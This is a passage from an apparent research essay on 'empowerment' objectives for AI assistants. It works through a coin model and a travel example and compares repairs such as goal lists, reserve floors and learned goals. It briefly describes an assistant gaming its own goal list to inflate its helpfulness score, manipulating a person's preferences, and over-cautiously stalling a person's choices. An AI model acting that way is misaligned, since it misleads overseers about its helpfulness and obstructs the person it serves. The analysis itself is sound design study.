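The proof about confirmations also applies only to a completely impatient assistant, which ignores the person's power after the choice. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* reports that a more patient assistant asks for confirmation more often. A long-term adviser would presumably be patient, so the woman might have to confirm her trip many times.

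The result also does not cover advice. An assistant could spend five years recommending that she wait and still obey when she says "book it".

### Who writes the list of goals?

Since goal-attainment power can count goals that a person has already met, a designer could try to pass the test by putting the right goals on the list. In the coin model, suppose the goals are to have heard at least one concert, at least two, and so on up to seven, plus one goal that is always satisfied. With γ at 0.99 and ζ at 2, a woman with seven coins who hasn't been to any concerts has a score of 2.90 bits. Spending on four concerts raises her score to 2.98.

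If the goals also include having at least one coin, at least two, and so on up to seven, she starts with 3.85 bits and has 3.44 after four concerts. The assistant then discourages her again, although neither the concerts nor her enjoyment of them has changed.

Heitzig and Potham recognize this problem, warning that a list can distort the measure if it splits some goals into many more variations than others. They suggest removing the choice of goals by making every possible state a goal. In the coin model, this would restore the penalty on spending that the hand-written list removed. Each number of coins would be one goal, and four concerts would reduce her score from 2.90 bits to 1.96, very close to the fall from 3 bits to 2 under empowerment.

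Another risk is that the assistant will influence the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that a robot maximizing goal attainment can game the choice of goals, and they leave the fix to a companion paper. For example, an assistant that built the list from its own model of the world could raise its score by distinguishing 50 kinds of bank balance but only one kind of holiday. It would then score very high on its own measure of helpfulness whenever someone saved money.

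Goal-attainment power therefore passes the test with some lists and fails it with others. The designer doesn't need to know what a particular person wants, but must judge what people in general value when deciding which experiences to list and how finely to divide them.

### Having enough

Another approach is to stop maximizing the woman's power. The assistant would make sure she keeps some minimum level of it and leave the rest to her.

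Heitzig and Potham mention two strict versions, in which people's long-term power must never decrease or must never fall below its starting level. They warn that these rules may be impossible to satisfy. The rules would also be worse than maximizing power for someone living on savings, because a ban on any decrease would forbid spending money on any concert.

A lower floor works better. In the coin model, a floor of 2 bits means keeping three coins, so a woman with seven coins could go to four concerts without objection, whether or not they led to anything else. The floor would also keep someone with strong present bias from spending everything in the first period. This objective passes the test for all coins above the floor.

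Someone has to decide how much is enough, and a floor in bits is a strange way to do it, because the number of coins it requires depends on which states the designer lists. With one kind of concert, a floor of 3 bits means keeping seven coins. If the designer lists jazz and chamber music separately, three coins are enough, because they allow ten combinations instead of four.

It would be more natural to set the floor in money or months of living expenses and let the person choose it. But people who fear running out of money may set it too high, and those who most need a reserve may set it at zero. A designer could choose one floor for everybody, but a reserve that suits a salaried 30-year-old would be wrong for a widow who might need a nursing home. The floor also has to fall toward the end of life, or the person will die with a reserve they were never free to spend.

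A floor doesn't determine what the assistant should do with the rest of her money. Heitzig and Potham suggest using their measure as a limit within which the assistant tries to serve the person it works for, perhaps by inferring her goals. In their version, the limit applies to everyone's combined power, so the effect of her spending also depends on who receives the money. If power depends only on coins, and each person's score is the logarithm of one more than the number they hold, a woman with seven coins raises the total by paying one to a musician who has three. If she has three and the musician has seven, the same payment lowers the total. Whether she may go to the musician's concert would then depend partly on how rich the musician is, which is defensible as a view of fairness but an odd basis for deciding whether she can attend.

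### Adding what the person wants

The most direct fix is to add the person's own goals to the objective, as Cannell would for short-term wishes. Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the equal sum over goals with an average weighted by how likely the person is to hold each one. The assistant would start out not knowing the person's goals and update the weights as it learned more. A designer could adjust how fast the assistant learns and forgets, making it behave more like a pure empowerer or more like an assistant that serves inferred goals.

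In the four-trip example, with γ at 0.99 and ζ at 2, the weighted average before the woman chooses is 0.98 whatever the assistant believes, because all four trips are equally attainable. After she goes to Patagonia, the average equals the assistant's probability that she wanted Patagonia. An assistant that looks one step ahead will therefore favor the trip only if it is more than 98% sure that she wants it. If it thinks all four trips are equally likely, it is only 25% sure.

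Matching the person's patience helps here. With γ at 0.9, the assistant needs to be only 81% sure, because waiting now loses more value. A clear statement such as "I've wanted to see Patagonia since I was twenty" might make it sure enough.

So the mixture passes the test if the assistant has good evidence of the goal. But the assistant then has to infer goals again, which empowerment was meant to avoid. If Patagonia isn't among the goals it considers, it can't infer that goal from any evidence.

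An assistant with a mixed objective should still handle mistakes better than one that relies on goal inference alone. When it is unsure which trip the woman wants, it keeps several open instead of booking the most likely one. A wrong guess then usually causes only a delay, which she can end by saying what she wants.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, combine options and goals in a different way. Their agent maximizes its own empowerment, but it may consider only patterns of behavior that achieve at least a set level of performance on a given task:

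maximize I(A; S′), subject to the average of Q(s, A) being at least Q̄

Q(s, A) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the actions A and then continues well, and Q̄ is the minimum allowed for that total. Setting this minimum is the reverse of setting a floor on options, because it guarantees a level of success at the goal and preserves options only as far as that guarantee allows.

Suppose a concert is worth 10 to the woman and an evening at home is worth 0. Without a minimum, the choice between them gives her a score of 1 bit. If the minimum is 9, the score counts only behavior that takes her to the concert at least nine times in ten, and it falls to 0.47 bits. If the minimum is 10, she must always go, and the score is 0. An assistant built this way would accept the lower score because meeting the minimum takes priority.

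Catenacci Volpi and Polani write that an agent may have to give up some empowerment to commit to a goal, and that options are most valuable when goals change often and unexpectedly. For example, a woman who has booked her trip might fall ill, so the assistant could choose refundable tickets and flexible dates without trying to talk her out of going.

Their formula passes the test more clearly than the others, but only because the designer supplies the goal and the minimum. They studied simulated agents pursuing their own tasks in grid worlds, so nobody had to find out what a person wanted. The only mixture tested with people is the Lunar Lander copilot, and its designers also knew the goal in advance.

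### Counting what people do with their choices

The remaining way to fix the objective is to reward experiences themselves. Two terms from the economist Amartya Sen help describe this change. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as hearing a concert or being well fed. A capability is a combination of functionings the person could choose.

In *Measuring Freedom*, Silva-Leander recalls Sen's comparison of a starving man with a fasting man. Neither eats, but the fasting man could. If we look only at what happens to them, we miss that difference, so Sen concluded that we should look at people's options too.

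Sen argued for adding capabilities to an account that lacked them, not for leaving out functionings. Empowerment has the opposite gap because it leaves out functionings, which are what people do with their options.

Silva-Leander's paper opens with the passage in Homer where Odysseus asks his crew to tie him to the mast, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He gives up almost every option he has to hear the Sirens sing and survive. An empowerment-maximizing assistant would have told him to plug his ears with wax, like his crew, so that he could pass the island with all his options, but he would not have heard the song.

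Economists also disagree about whether a count of options measures freedom. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) started from three plausible assumptions: all situations with a single option offer the same freedom, a choice between two options offers more freedom than having only one of them, and adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which set offers more freedom.

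Together, these assumptions require us to rank sets by how many options they contain. If a jazz ticket alone and a chamber ticket alone offer equal freedom, they still do after we add a film ticket to each. Repeating this step shows that all pairs are equal, then all sets of three, and so on. The second assumption makes larger sets rank above smaller ones. Pattanaik and Xu call this counting rule the "naive principle."

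The principle implies that a choice among three concerts the woman would hate offers as much freedom as a choice among three she would love. Many people would reject the first assumption because being able only to go to a concert seems better, and perhaps freer, than being able only to stay in a cell. If we drop this assumption, we can weight options by how good they are. But then we need to know what she values, and an assistant with this objective could raise her score by persuading her to like whatever she already has.

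A better measure of freedom would still measure only what she could do. To pass the test, the assistant must also count functionings. Suppose the designer adds 1 bit to the coin model's seven-period totals for each concert. The plan with four late concerts then comes first with 23.7 bits, followed by the plan with no concerts at 21.0 and the plan with four early concerts at 20.7.

The assistant would now encourage her to go, but as late as possible. A larger credit per concert wouldn't change the timing, because the early and late plans both contain four concerts and get the same credit. To make the assistant favor the early plan, the designer also has to discount later periods. If the assistant applies a factor of 0.9 per period to both options and concerts, the early plan scores higher than the late one once each concert is worth more than about 2.2 bits.

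The mathematics of options doesn't determine whether a concert is worth 0.2 bits or 20. The woman could set the value herself, but she would have to do the same for card games and walks, and people aren't used to valuing their evenings in bits. A designer could instead write a general list of worthwhile functionings. Heitzig and Potham note that even a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile, and a list of everything worth doing would be much longer.

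### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | What it fixes | What it costs | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching patience** | Gives more weight to options she can use soon | Spending is still only a loss; the designer must decide whose patience to copy | Simulations with different discount factors, none matched to a real person |
| **Goal-attainment power** | Can credit goals she has already attained; obeys orders in a simple model | Results depend on the list of goals | Five training runs in one grid world, with nothing to spend |
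| **A floor on options** | Lets her spend freely above a reserve | Someone must set "enough," and the assistant needs another aim above it | None with an assistant |
| **A guaranteed level of performance** | Protects a known goal while keeping spare options | The designer must know the goal and set the minimum | Simulated agents in grid worlds |
| **A mixture with learned goals** | Supports a final purchase once the assistant is sure she wants it | Brings back goal inference | One copilot with 20 people and a known goal |
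| **Credit for experiences** | Gives enjoyment a value of its own | Someone must decide what each experience is worth | None with an assistant |

Some of these repairs work better together. A woman with $60,000 could tell an assistant to keep $20,000 in reserve, check with her once before booking anything she can't cancel, and otherwise help with whatever she decides to do. That assistant would help her go to Patagonia. It would have to understand her instructions, but not have a complete theory of her values. It would also need very little from the empowerment measure, because she sets the reserve in dollars and decides for herself whether to travel.
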